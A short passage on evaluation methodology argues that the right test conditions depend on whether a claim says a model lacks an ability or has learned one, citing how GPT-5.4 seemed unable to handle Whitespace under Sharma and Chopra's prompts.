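The right test conditions depend on the claim. To show that a model can't use an interface, researchers should give it good tools and a large budget, since a single working set-up would refute the claim. Judged by Sharma and Chopra's prompts, GPT-5.4 would have appeared to have no ability in Whitespace. Researchers who claim that a model has learned an interface should remove any tools that would let it succeed without having learned it.
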